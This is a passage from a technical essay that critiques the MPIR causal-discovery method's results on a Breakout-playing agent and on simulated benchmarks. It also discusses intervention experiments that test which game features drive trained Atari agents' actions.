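The linear Granger test's failure to find anything useful is odder, since it also fits weighted sums of past values. The reason may be how it turns a regression into a score. Explaining 6% of the reward's variance gives a log ratio of only ln(1/0.94) = 0.06. A ball in flight is almost perfectly predictable from its own past, but any column that happens to halve the tiny remaining error scores ln 2 = 0.69. Arrows into the ball's position could therefore outrank the arrows into reward.

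The brick count poses the opposite problem for MPIR. It ranges over 60 bricks in the invented record, so its standard deviation is 17.3 and the loss of one brick is a change of only 0.058 standard deviations. A forecaster who knows the current count but never foresees a hit has a mean squared error of

0.0196 × 0.058² = 0.000065,

where 0.0196 is the variance of a 2% event. That is less than 0.01% of the column's variance, far below the 0.3% or so at which MPIR starts to keep a source. Ordinary brick hits therefore cannot produce any arrow into the brick count, whether the true ball-y → bricks or the false reward → bricks. MPIR's list contains neither. So the absence of the false arrow does not show that the method can tell it from a true one.

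If the record runs on from one game to the next, each restart refills the wall at once, and the bricks variable jumps by about 3.5 standard deviations. One such jump in 3,000 steps adds about 0.004 to the mean squared error, about sixty times as much as all the ordinary hits combined. The jump follows the ball's fall past the paddle, so ball-y could predict it. An arrow ball-y → bricks could then appear because lost balls end games rather than because balls break bricks.

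### How bricks can predict reward

Wu and colleagues count the arrow bricks → reward as part of the chain ball-y → bricks → reward, in which the ball removes a brick and the removal brings points. But they also say that the brick disappears and the reward arrives in the same step. MPIR predicts each value only from earlier steps, so it cannot have used the brick's disappearance to predict that reward, and the arrow needs another explanation.

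The count from earlier steps can still help in another way, because ball height and brick count together predict a hit better than height alone. When the wall is full, a rising ball hits it low down. Once the bottom rows have gone, a ball at that height flies on without scoring. If the reward column contains the points on the screen, the count may also predict the size of the next reward, because the bricks that survive longest tend to be in the higher rows, whose colours are worth different points.

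On this reading, the arrow is correct in the interventional sense, because putting the bottom row back would change when the next reward arrives. But it represents the effect of the wall's state before a hit, rather than the points scored for breaking a brick.

### The two false arrows of kernel Granger

A brick hit changes three columns at once: the reward arrives, the count falls and the ball turns round. In the invented six-step game, the ball's height was 90 at step 1, then 100 with a reward at step 2, then 90 again at step 3. Someone who continues the line from 90 to 100 expects 110 at step 3. The formula

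next height = 2 × last height − height before that − 20 × last reward

gives the correct 90. Reward predicts the ball's next position because it marks the bounce, although changing the points on the scoreboard would not move the ball.

Whether this counts as a false positive is debatable. Bricks do deflect the ball, so bricks → ball-y is a true arrow in the game's physics, and it is hard to distinguish in the data from reward → ball-y because the brick count and the reward change together. Wu and colleagues allow for this kind of confusion when they accept ball-y → reward alongside ball-y → bricks. By the same standard, kernel Granger's result here would not be a false positive.

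This result is still puzzling. If every brick is worth one point, the fall in the brick column gives the same information as the reward, so the reward should add nothing to a test that already uses the bricks. Perhaps the points varied with colour, or perhaps the difference in scale mattered. After rescaling, a hit is a spike of 7 standard deviations in the reward column but a dip of 0.06 in the brick column, and a method that discards faint patterns to avoid overfitting could keep the spike and discard the dip.

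Scale could also explain reward → bricks. After a recent reward, the next brick is unlikely to fall for a while, because the ball flies away from the wall after most hits, but another brick may fall soon if the ball is bouncing behind the wall. The brick column's own past contains this information, but only as a series of faint dips.

A simpler possibility is that the file records each reward one row before the brick count changes. Programs often save a state together with the reward for the action taken in that state. A reward in row 5 would then correspond to a brick that disappears in row 6, so reward would predict bricks almost perfectly. The statement that both change in the same step is evidence against this, unless it refers to steps of the game rather than rows of the file. Anyone with the dataset could check whether the count falls in the same row as the reward or in the next one.

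MPIR reported no arrow reward → ball-y, possibly again because of its penalty on information. If the ball covers 2% of its vertical range per step, a forecast that misses a bounce is off by 4% of the range, or 0.14 standard deviations. With bounces off bricks on 2% of steps, the mean squared error is 0.0004. Including the reward with little enough noise to detect its spikes, two standard deviations on each of three past steps, adds about 0.0007 to the objective, so leaving it out gives a lower total. If the ball covered 10% of its range per step, the error would be about 0.01, and MPIR should then report the same arrow as kernel Granger.

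### The two false arrows of transfer entropy

Wu and colleagues count ball-y → ball-x as an error, presumably because the ball's height does not push it sideways, but the arrow looks defensible. The paddle changes the ball's path when the two meet, which happens only when the ball is low, so height helps to predict when the sideways motion is about to change. Height is also a cause in the interventional sense, because lifting a ball that is about to touch the paddle would change its horizontal position ten steps later. The reference graph may therefore be too sparse.

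Estimation error could have produced or strengthened it as well. With three past steps of six series, the estimator has to compare points that each consist of 19 numbers, 18 for the pasts and one for the target's present value. If all 19 varied evenly and independently, the region around a point that holds its three nearest neighbours among 45,000 would stretch over

(3/45,000)^(1/19) = 0.60

of the range of every number. Successive positions are closely related, so the true figure is lower. Treating the 19 numbers as only six independent ones still gives 20%. A ball that moves by 2% of its range per step may be rising or falling anywhere inside such a region. The estimator then no longer knows which way the ball is going, and other columns can appear to add information that the ball's own past in fact contains.

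The same coarseness may explain the bricks → action link. As the wall thins, the bricks and the action drift together. If the estimator holds the ball's position only roughly constant, some of that shared drift remains and looks like an influence of the bricks.

### Is bricks → action false at all?

The agent's network receives the whole screen, including the wall, and future reward depends on how many bricks are left. The wall therefore very probably affects the network's activations, but it is unclear whether it ever changes the agent's action.

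There is a good reason why the bricks might affect the agent's actions. On a page for recorded expert play, the Farama Foundation describes the game's best-known trick, which is to break through the wall and let the ball "wreak havoc on the other ...". A player who wants to do this has to aim at the part of the wall that is already thin, and so must move differently for different walls. If the agent had learned something like this, bricks → action would be true. The number of bricks would still be a poor measure of the wall's shape, since the same number can leave a hole on the left, on the right or nowhere.

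But the ball could also explain the link, because it leaves the agent more time to do nothing once the wall is thin. A measure that conditions properly on the ball's height should remove the link, though the nearest-neighbour estimate may not.

The agent may still use the bricks even though MPIR found no arrow from them to its actions. If it used the wall only now and then to choose between LEFT and RIGHT, the influence could easily be too weak for MPIR to detect. Counting this arrow as an error for transfer entropy and its absence as a success for MPIR assumes that the agent ignores the bricks, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

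Every arrow into the action has the same weakness. Some of the reference graph follows from the rules of the game, such as a button moving the paddle or a ball removing a brick. But only the trained network determines what drives the agent's actions, and the authors filled in the cells for these arrows by reasoning about what a sensible player would do. These cells have the least support, even though they are the ones that matter for explaining why the agent acts as it does.

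### How far the comparison goes

The evidence comes from one record of one agent playing one game. Wu and colleagues give no error bars for Breakout and mention no repeated runs from different starting weights, although they did such runs for their heart and breath data. Some of MPIR's arrows may therefore be due to chance in a single run.

They also show the Breakout results as shades of colour with no numerical score, although they had a grid of scores and a reference graph, which are all that AUC-PR requires. If they skipped the significance threshold here too, the claim "without finding false positives" depends on how dark a cell has to be to count as an arrow.

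The lead over kernel Granger is small. Each method found four correct arrows, and kernel Granger added two false ones, at least one of which is debatable. Splitting these ten arrows at random into groups of four and six would put both false ones in the group of six one time in three.

The comparison with transfer entropy, mutual information and causal influence has a different flaw. All three relied on nearest-neighbour estimates, which can be badly wrong for columns with many repeated values, as half of the columns here have (action, bricks and reward). The estimator may therefore be responsible for the three measures' poor results. Recomputing the measures on the same record with an estimator built for mixed data would show how much of MPIR's advantage remains.

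Testing a second agent would also help. The Farama Foundation offers recordings of expert Breakout play by an agent trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. An analyst would first need to convert the recordings into columns for the ball, the paddle and the bricks. If the arrows into the action were the same for both agents, they might reflect what the game requires of any good player. Any difference would be more interesting, because the game's rules are the same for both agents and could not explain it.

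## How the method does where the true graph is known

In a simulation, the correct causal arrows are known because the equations specify them. Wu and colleagues also tested MPIR on simulated series, and MPIR beat the older measures on all but the smallest graphs. Another group later ran the same code on two other simulations, where it ranked arrows no better than chance.

### Scoring a ranking of arrows

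Both tests score a whole ranking, so no threshold is needed. AUC-ROC (often written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. To compute AUC-PR, one goes down the ranking from the top, records at each true arrow what share of the arrows so far are true, and averages these shares.

Suppose four arrows, ranked from highest score to lowest, are true, false, true and false. There are four ways to pair a true arrow with a false one, and the true arrow ranks higher in three of them, so AUC-ROC is 0.75. AUC-PR is based on the share of arrows that are true among those ranked so far. That share is 1/1 at the first true arrow and 2/3 at the second, and their average gives an AUC-PR of 0.83. Random scores give an AUC-ROC of 0.5 and an AUC-PR close to the share of possible arrows that are true.

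### The authors' own simulations

Wu and colleagues generated between 3 and 30 series with the rule

next value of i = softplus( Σ A · tanh(B · past value of j) ) + noise,

where the sum runs over all series j and their last three steps. The function tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. Each possible arrow had a probability of one half of being present. The strengths A varied widely, with 95% of them between 0.14 and 7.1 in size, so some true arrows were very faint. For each number of series there were ten datasets with different graphs, and each dataset had 9,500 examples.

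The table gives the average AUC-PR in per cent.

| Measure | 3 series | 5 series | 10 series | 30 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPIR | 97.5 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 76.3 |
| Kernel Granger | 99.3 | 96.5 | 90.0 | 73.1 |
| Elastic net | 99.1 | 95.7 | 83.6 | 69.1 |
| Mutual information | 90.5 | 90.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 |
| Transfer entropy | 93.5 | 91.6 | 76.2 | 55.7 |
| Linear Granger | 99.4 | 92.0 | 79.4 | 52.4 |
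| Causal influence | 67.5 | 59.3 | 42.7 | 44.6 |
| Random scores | 60.0 | 51.6 | 41.3 | 44.3 |

Kernel Granger scores higher than MPIR with 3 series and with 4, where the scores are 99.3 and 98.4. MPIR ranks first from 5 series on. With 10 series it leads kernel Granger by 3.5 points, about as much as either method's scores vary across the ten datasets. Both methods were tested on the same datasets, so comparing their scores on each one could show whether the lead is reliable, but the paper gives only averages and standard deviations.

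Nonlinearity can't fully explain the decline of the linear methods, though Wu and colleagues attribute it to that. Elastic net and linear Granger both fit weighted sums of past values, yet at 30 series elastic net is 17 points ahead of linear Granger and not far behind kernel Granger. How a method turns its regression into a score evidently matters a good deal too. MPIR loses 21 points between 3 and 30 series. Its networks had only 8 units per layer, and Wu and colleagues tried larger ones only at 10 series, so the networks may have been too small for 30.

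The simulation also suits MPIR because it meets the method's assumptions. The series have independent noise at every step, the record contains every cause, and nothing acts within a single step. Wu and colleagues chose λ, the weight on MPIR's information penalty, using these synthetic data, but ran kernel Granger with its default settings. MPIR scores around 97 on synthetic data with six series, the number in a Breakout record. But a game record breaks several of the method's assumptions, so these scores may not carry over to Breakout.

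### What a score without direction could reach

A method can score well on this test without finding the direction of influence. A symmetric score, for example, always gives X → Y and Y → X the same number. If each arrow is present independently with probability one half, a quarter of all pairs of series have arrows both ways, half have one arrow, and a quarter have none. The best possible symmetric score ranks the pairs in that order.

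Now draw a true arrow and a false arrow at random. The true arrow comes from a two-way pair half the time and from a one-way pair otherwise. The false arrow comes from an empty pair half the time and from a one-way pair otherwise. The ranking is right unless both come from one-way pairs, which has a probability of one quarter. In that case it does no better than a coin toss. The expected AUC-ROC is therefore

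3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875.

If each arrow is present with some other probability p, the same argument gives a ceiling of 1 − p(1 − p)/2, which is lowest at p = ½. The average ceiling is somewhat lower in small graphs because the loss grows with the square of the number of one-way pairs, so graphs that happen to have many such pairs pull the average down.

| AUC-ROC in per cent | 3 series | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
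|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ceiling for a symmetric score | 80.9 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| Mutual information | 84.1 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 87.2 | 81.3 | 72.0 |
| MPIR | 95.3 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.2 | 76.8 |

With up to 10 series, MPIR scores far above the highest score possible for a method that finds links but not their directions, so it must have found directions as well as links. With 30 series, it scores below that level.

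Wu and colleagues describe the mutual information baseline as symmetric, but its average scores for up to 8 series are above the ceiling for a symmetric measure. A lucky draw of ten graphs could explain one such average, but it is a poor explanation at 5 series, where the ceiling varies by about 8 points from one random graph to the next and the reported scores vary by only 1.8. Influences in these data also take at least one step to arrive, so same-time mutual information would pick up only indirect traces of them. This suggests that the synthetic test used the lagged formula printed in the paper, which is not symmetric, even though the Breakout grid is symmetric. If so, the baseline could detect direction, and MPIR's lead of nearly 17 points at 10 series means more than it would against a measure that cannot.

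### Heart rate and breathing

Wu and colleagues also applied MPIR to the recording of a sleep apnea patient that Schreiber had used. The score from heart to breath was clearly positive and the reverse score was practically zero, whether the network was given one past step or twenty. They count this as a success because earlier methods had found the same dominant direction. But the true graph for this patient is unknown, and the near-zero score may be a miss, since breathing normally changes heart rate. Alexandre and Finc used that effect to check their own method, which detected it in 93% of the ten-minute segments from six recordings of healthy sleepers.

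### The independent test

*Amortized Causal Discovery* (Löwe, Madras and colleagues, 2020) introduced a rival method and compared it with MPIR and several others, using Wu's published code. The first dataset consists of Kuramoto oscillators. Each oscillator runs through its own cycle, and a link lets one oscillator pull another's phase towards its own. The test set has 200 systems of five oscillators, and each system has its own one-way and two-way links. The second, Netsim, simulates brain scans of 50 people, with 15 brain regions and 200 time steps per person. All 50 have the same graph.

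| AUC-ROC | Kuramoto | Netsim |
|---|---|---|
| MPIR | 0.502 | 0.484 |
| Transfer entropy | 0.560 | 0.543 |
| Neural Granger | 0.574 | 0.624 |
| Mutual information | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Linear Granger | 0.647 | 0.503 |
| Löwe and colleagues' method | 0.952 | 0.688 |

Both of MPIR's results are indistinguishable from chance (0.5). On the oscillators it came last, behind the linear Granger test that it had easily outperformed on Wu and colleagues' larger graphs.

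In a sparse graph like Netsim's, AUC-ROC mostly rewards finding the linked pairs, so mutual information could win there without getting any direction right. If a tenth of all possible arrows are true and none run both ways, a score that ranks every linked pair above every unlinked one, but gives both directions the same value, reaches an AUC-ROC of 0.94. Linear Granger was at chance on Netsim too. Blood oxygen responds slowly to brain activity, which may blur the time lags that all the Granger-type methods depend on.

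Why did MPIR do so badly? Löwe and colleagues don't investigate, so what follows is conjecture.

MPIR may well have had too little data. The test systems were at most 99 steps long, and it had to learn each one from scratch. With MPIR's default settings, a network for five series has 281 adjustable weights, and it would have had fewer than 100 examples to learn from, compared with 9,500 in Wu and colleagues' test. A network with so few examples can memorise them, and the noise it learns for each input then reflects chance patterns in the data. Linear Granger has far fewer weights to fit.

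The settings may also have been wrong for oscillators. An oscillator moves smoothly, so its own past predicts nearly all of its next value, and a neighbour adds very little. MPIR drops any source that explains less than a minimum share of the target's variance, about 0.3% for a series with variance 1. The oscillator series had a standard deviation of about 0.6, which raises the minimum to about 0.8% unless the series were rescaled first. If most neighbours fell below this minimum, most arrows would tie at a score of zero, and the AUC-ROC would be very close to 0.5. The linear Granger score has no such minimum, since it compares the neighbour's contribution with the remaining error. Löwe and colleagues report the settings they tried for other neural methods but none for MPIR. In *Data Generating Process to Evaluate Causal Discovery Techniques for Time Series Data*, Lawrence, Kaiser and colleagues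 (2021) found that prominent methods are generally sensitive to their settings and get notably worse when their assumptions fail.

A third difference is that Löwe and colleagues trained their method on up to 50,000 other systems with the same physics, and its inputs on the oscillators included phase and velocity. Because of these advantages, 0.952 doesn't measure what MPIR could have achieved from one short record.

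The test gives reasons both to trust and to doubt MPIR on Breakout. The 45,000 steps of play are much closer to the number in Wu and colleagues' own simulations. But the ball and paddle move smoothly and without noise, as the oscillators do, so MPIR could easily miss influences on their positions. It is less likely to miss influences on the action, because a button press is harder to predict from earlier presses.

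### Learning from many records at once

Löwe and colleagues call their approach amortized causal discovery because one model, trained on many records, can infer the graph of a new record without further training. An encoder network reads a whole record and gives each possible arrow a probability. A decoder network then predicts the next step of every series, passing information only along the arrows the encoder predicted. Training adjusts both networks to improve the decoder's predictions and never uses the true graphs. A variant that fits the arrows to each test record needed fewer than 50 training systems to beat every older method on the oscillators.

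The approach requires that all recordings come from systems that follow the same rules and differ only in which variables influence which. Recordings of many agents playing Breakout would only partly meet this requirement. The physics of the ball is the same for all of them, but two agents that both respond to ball-x may respond in quite different ways.

### Neural Granger networks and false arrows

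Neural Granger causality, which dates from 2018, is simpler than MPIR and remains a common baseline. It trains one network per target and penalizes the weights that connect each source to the first layer. The inferred graph has an arrow from a source to the target unless all of that source's weights shrink to zero.

That rule sets no limit on false arrows. Alexandre and Finc ran neural Granger on eight simulated recordings of brain and body signals from which they had removed every link, and it drew at least one false arrow in four of them. Eight recordings are too few for a precise rate, but the method had an advantage, because they had chosen its penalty on weights by comparing results with a known graph, which wouldn't be available in practice. In their main simulations, which did contain links, neural Granger found 77% of the true arrows and drew 13% of the possible false ones. Their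 own method can also use a small network, but it draws an arrow only if the network improves predictions on data held back from training or if an ordinary linear test finds one. This version drew a false arrow in 5 of 64 recordings without links, roughly in line with a 5% error rate.

MPIR without its optional threshold has a similar weakness, since any positive W could count as an arrow. The AUC scores in this section would not reveal this, because they depend only on how the arrows are ranked, not on how many are accepted.

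### Rivers, traffic and a thousand variables

Newer benchmarks are designed to be harder. *CausalTime* (2023) generates realistic time series with a known graph, and *TimeGraph* (2025) adds trends, seasonal patterns and hidden common causes to synthetic data. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) uses real measurements of river flow in Germany, taken every 15 minutes for five years at over 1,000 stations. In the true graph, arrows point downstream, and rain is a hidden common cause that can affect many stations at once.

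On more than 7,500 groups of five connected river stations, linear Granger had an average AUC-ROC of 0.80 and a deep Granger-type network had 0.78. Drawing an arrow from every smaller river to every larger one, with no causal discovery, gave 0.75. These figures favor methods with many settings, because Stein and colleagues report the best setting for each method, which nobody could pick without knowing the graph. They found no evidence that nonlinear methods did better than linear ones. Training across records helped. A network that had learned from synthetic data to map time series directly to graphs improved on every set of test graphs after further training on Bavarian rivers, and it then beat the best of the other methods on half of the sets.

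*SCDM* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shares learning across targets instead of across records. It has one network for all series and a table of arrow strengths, and trains both by meta-learning. In each round, it picks a few targets, briefly adapts a temporary copy of the network to each, and changes the shared network and table so that such copies predict better on other stretches of the record.

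On simulated brain scans with 100 regions, SCDM reached an AUC-ROC of 0.867, compared with 0.661 for the next best method and 0.624 for neural Granger. UnCLe did better on a small nonlinear benchmark, scoring 0.947 to SCDM's 0.916. With 1,000 variables, SCDM ran for about 800 seconds and reached 0.645, which was ahead of its two competitors but not far above chance. It also scored nearly nine million possible arrows between 3,000 traffic sensors in under a minute, but the true graph for that data is unknown.

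None of these three comparisons from 2025 and 2026 includes MPIR, so how it compares with current methods is unknown. Some of its difficulties persist in its successors. Wang and colleagues added a variable that was correlated with a true cause but had no influence, much as a paddle's position tracks the ball's, and SCDM ranked it above the true cause in 5 of 30 runs. One of SCDM's two ways of scoring arrows keeps a single source and sets all the others to zero. This would work badly for an agent that responds to the gap between ball and paddle, because neither position is much use alone. The other way reads the strength directly from the table and avoids this problem.

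## Testing an inferred arrow by changing the game

Unlike a sleeping patient's night, a game can be restarted from any step with one thing changed. Someone who has both the agent and the game's program can stop play, move the ball and see which button the agent presses next. Such an experiment can refute an arrow inferred from a trajectory. Wu and colleagues had their own copy of Breakout, so they could have tested their arrows into the action this way instead of comparing them with a graph they had drawn by hand.

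### Moving only the ball

A test of ball-x → action could run as follows.

1. Switch off the agent's training and its random moves, so that the same screen always produces the same action. Let it play, and save the complete game state at 1,000 widely spaced steps.
2. Load a saved state and shift the ball sideways by, say, 10 units. Leave its height, its velocity, the paddle and the bricks alone.
3. Redraw the recent frames. A DQN sees the last four, so shift the ball by 10 units in all of them.
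4. Run the network on the original frames and on the edited ones, and note the value it gives each action.
5. Compare the gaps between the actions' values, since only these decide the action.
6. Repeat this for the other saved states and for shifts of several sizes in both directions, and count how often the preferred action changes.

At step 4 of the invented record, the ball is at 78, the paddle is at 76 and the agent does nothing. Suppose its values for LEFT, NOOP and RIGHT are 4.0, 4.3 and 4.2, and the edit changes them to 3.5, 3.9 and 4.4. RIGHT was 0.1 behind NOOP and is now 0.5 ahead, so the action changes to RIGHT.

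If this happens in 300 of the 1,000 states, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. The standard error assumes that the states are independent, which starting many games doesn't guarantee. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) notes that in its standard Pong setup the random seed only sets the number of idle steps at the start, which gives 30 distinct starting states. The average can also hide differences between states. If the ball is low on the screen in a third of the saved states, a 30% average could mean that this happens in 80% of those states and 5% of the rest.

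Further edits to the same state show how the agent uses the ball's position. This is what the invented ball-chasing agent would do:

| Edit at step 4 | ball-x | paddle-x | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 76 | NOOP |
| Ball 10 units to the right | 88 | 76 | RIGHT |
| Paddle 10 units to the right | 78 | 86 | LEFT |
| Both 10 units to the right | 88 | 86 | NOOP |

Both positions influence the action, but shifting both by the same amount doesn't change it, so the agent responds to the gap between them. All three arrows scored zero on transfer entropy once the record had a column for the gap. The experiment avoids this problem because adding a column to the record doesn't change the game or the agent.

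The same approach can test combinations of conditions. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) edits single parts of the state in Crafter, a survival game, and compares a frozen network's predictions of future reward. If the network has learned the game's rules, adding a diamond should raise the prediction by a large amount only when the agent also has the iron pickaxe.

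An analyst can also continue the game after an edit to see the edit's later effects. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* does this for a Pong agent whose screen sometimes went black. One game of about 1,860 steps had 15 blackouts, and only two were causal. All 15 came before the final score, so the order of events in a record of the game would not identify those two.

### When the edit misleads

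Suppose the ball was at 60, 66, 72 and 78 in the last four frames, and the analyst moves it only in the newest one, to 88. The ball now seems to have jumped 16 units in one step instead of 6. If the agent reacts, it may be reacting to the ball's apparent speed rather than its new position. Shifting the ball in every frame avoids this, but it can put the ball inside a wall or a brick. It is safer to go back three decisions, move the ball at that point and replay the recorded actions, so that the game draws the frames. The analyst then has to discard cases where the moved ball bounces off something new. An agent with internal memory needs a longer replay, because its memory also has to match the edited past.

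In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) call an edit "fat-hand" if it unintentionally changes other relevant things. For example, moving the ball sideways may also put it on course for a different brick. If the agent plans that far ahead, it reacts partly to the brick.

An edited state may also be unlike anything the agent saw in training. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a reward that always lay in the southern quarter of a room. It succeeded with probability 0.986 there, but only 0.230 when they moved the reward to the north. An analyst who tested only the northern quarter might conclude that the reward's position hardly affects this agent's actions. If a neural network generates the edited screens, it may also leave out important objects. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a Ms. Pac-Man screen generated to illustrate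 when the agent would go left instead of right, and Ms. Pac-Man is missing from it. The safest edits are small shifts that keep objects within the range of positions in the record.

Redundant cues can hide a real influence. If an agent can get the same information from two objects and falls back on one when the other looks wrong, moving either object alone may not change its actions, although moving both would. The remedy is to move suspected substitutes both separately and together, as in the table.

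### Saliency maps put to the test

Before such experiments were common, researchers often explained Atari agents with saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three hypotheses of this kind with ToyBox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers edit every part of the state. The agents had learned with A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together.

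The Breakout hypothesis was that the agent aims at tunnels, the gaps through which a ball can get behind the wall. The saliency map was bright around a tunnel, which seemed to support this. Atrey and colleagues tested it by sliding the whole brick pattern sideways, which moved the tunnel too. An agent that recognised tunnels should have produced a similar bright patch at the new place, but the patch faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when it moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not preserve the pattern either. The brightness therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. But they measured saliency rather than button presses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bricks influence the action. Comparing the action values before and after sliding the bricks would answer that.

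The second hypothesis concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps nearly always highlighted the displayed score. The experimenters changed only this number. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four edits changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the damage was greatest when the score changed erratically. So the displayed score influenced the agent's actions, although it has no effect on the game. A reference graph based on how a sensible player would act would omit the arrow from score to action, and a method that found it would be wrongly marked down.

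It was hard to tell from the maps which edits did harm, because the brightness of the score changed in nearly the same way over time under all four. Across time steps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.286 for any edit and any of three types of map, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. For one type of map, the text describes all but one of the correlations as insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values seem to have been calculated as if about 1,000 successive steps were independent, so they are probably too small.

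The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. The recorded frames supported this for one of the five enemies, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency. When the experimenters moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.028, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Testing a chain of arrows

Déletang and colleagues used a simulator in which every random choice comes from a stored seed. The same seed reproduces the same game, so an analyst can rewind to any step, change something and start a new branch. The analyst first places the trained agent in test environments and changes things to see how it reacts, which suggests what questions to ask and which variables to use. The analyst then draws a causal graph of the hypotheses, estimates its probabilities from simulated games with and without interventions, and uses the graph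 to calculate answers. They can check those answers with further runs in the simulator.

In one of their cases, a room contains a key, and a reward lies behind a door that is open in some games and closed in others. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, agent B only with closed ones. They ask whether the chain door → key → reward describes each agent.

Having the key makes agent A more likely to get the reward, so the arrow key → reward is real, but the effect is hard to see in ordinary play. There, agent A gets the reward with probability 0.974 when it has picked up the key and 0.989 when it hasn't, because it mostly leaves the key only when the door is open. When the experimenters decided whether it had the key, regardless of the door, its success rate was 0.979 with the key and 0.497 without it.

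Testing the arrow door → key meant setting the door to closed or open. Agent A picked up the key with probability 0.998 when the door was closed and 0.513 when it was open. Agent B's probabilities were 0.998 and 0.996, respectively, so the door did not influence its choice.

To measure the whole chain, they combined the two steps:

f(door) = Σ_k P(reward | do(key = k)) · P(key = k | do(door)).

For agent A, this gives

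closed: 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978,

open: 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744.

The difference is 0.234 for agent A and about 0.001 for agent B, so only agent A uses the chain. The size of the difference is harder to interpret. With an open door, agent A gets the reward with probability 0.995, not 0.744. The formula averages the success rate without a key over both open and closed doors, but a missing key only matters when the door is closed.

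An analyst could test action → paddle-x → ball-x in Breakout in the same two steps, by forcing a button press and then placing the paddle. Déletang and colleagues give no error bars, and they admit that finding the right hypothesis takes ingenuity and a lot of work. Trajectory methods could help by ranking the arrows worth testing.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, such a list could easily have looked wrong to the game's designers. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* reported in 2021 that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball often scored the 21 points needed to win. But the same agents did no better than random button presses when they played a person or an opponent that tracked the ball only as it approached.

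Delfosse and colleagues found a likely reason in 2024 by building agents that choose actions with a readable decision tree. In one Pong situation, the tree chose the action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlated at 0.996. Delfosse and colleagues suspect that the paddle is also the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

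With a correlation that high, the ball's height explains 99.2% of the variance in the height of the opponent's paddle. The two columns would predict the agent's action almost equally well, and MPIR could select either. Most people would expect the arrow to start at the ball, and opponent-y → action would count as a false positive against a reference graph based on that expectation.

Contrary to that expectation, both the decision-tree agents and ordinary deep networks dropped to the level of random play when the opponent was hidden. Agents trained without the opponent among their inputs could play whether or not it was visible, so the ball provides enough information, but the original agents had learned to rely on the opponent.

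### Altered games since 2025

Later agents have the same weakness as those in these older experiments. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues tested six standard algorithms on altered versions of 17 Atari games, with 30 plays per version. Because the games' source code is not public, they changed values in the console's memory during play. For example, they froze the Pong opponent while the ball was heading for the agent by repeatedly overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

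The table shows typical scores for four of the algorithms. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. i-DQN is a recent variant of DQN, and IMPALA learns from many copies of a game in parallel.

| Version | DQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, original | 19 | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | −15 | −18 | −15 | 6 |
| Breakout, original | 123 | 259 | 391 | 303 |
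| Breakout, all bricks red | 144 | 103 | 413 | 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 4 | 8 | 4 | 76 |

Three of the four agents went from winning almost every point in Pong to losing heavily. IMPALA's small drop is within the margin of error, so reliance on the opponent's paddle is common but not inevitable. It is unclear whether IMPALA's larger network or its training made the difference, because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of PPO's network.

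The drop in score shows that the opponent's paddle matters, but not how the agent uses it. A more precise test would raise the opponent's paddle by 10 units and check whether the agent's paddle ends up too high by a similar amount. If the agent were failing only because the screen was unfamiliar, we would not expect its misses to favor that direction.

The Breakout results are relevant to the disputed arrow bricks → action. Making all the bricks red had no clear effect on DQN, PPO or IMPALA, but it cut i-DQN's score by more than half. The wall's appearance evidently affects how some agents play and not others, so one reference graph can't be right for all of them. But these results don't test whether the number of bricks, the variable Wu and colleagues recorded, affects the action.

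Recolouring the paddle and ball ruined the play of all four agents, but this is little evidence for or against the arrow ball-x → action. The ball moved exactly as before, and the networks probably no longer recognised it or the paddle. A PPO agent that received the objects as simple masks without colour scored 259 in the original game and 256 in the recoloured one.

Human scores suggest that the altered games were not simply harder. Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people play 15 of the games, first in the original version and then in an altered one. Average scores rose in 13 games, including Pong with the freezing opponent and Breakout with the red paddle and ball. Everyone played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it could hardly have offset an increase in difficulty large enough to account for the agents' collapse.

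In the newest tests, reported in *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch. They trained PPO agents on 15 of them, including Breakout and Pong, and then altered the games. Performance again mostly dropped and rarely improved. The rewritten games also remove the practical obstacle to the ball-x test, because an analyst can change an object's position or velocity between any two steps. Training on 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so repeating a test on many separately trained agents is feasible. However, the analyst has to train the agents in the same simulator that will run the edits, because small differences between simulators are enough to break agents trained on the original Atari versions.

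## Other causal graphs of trained agents

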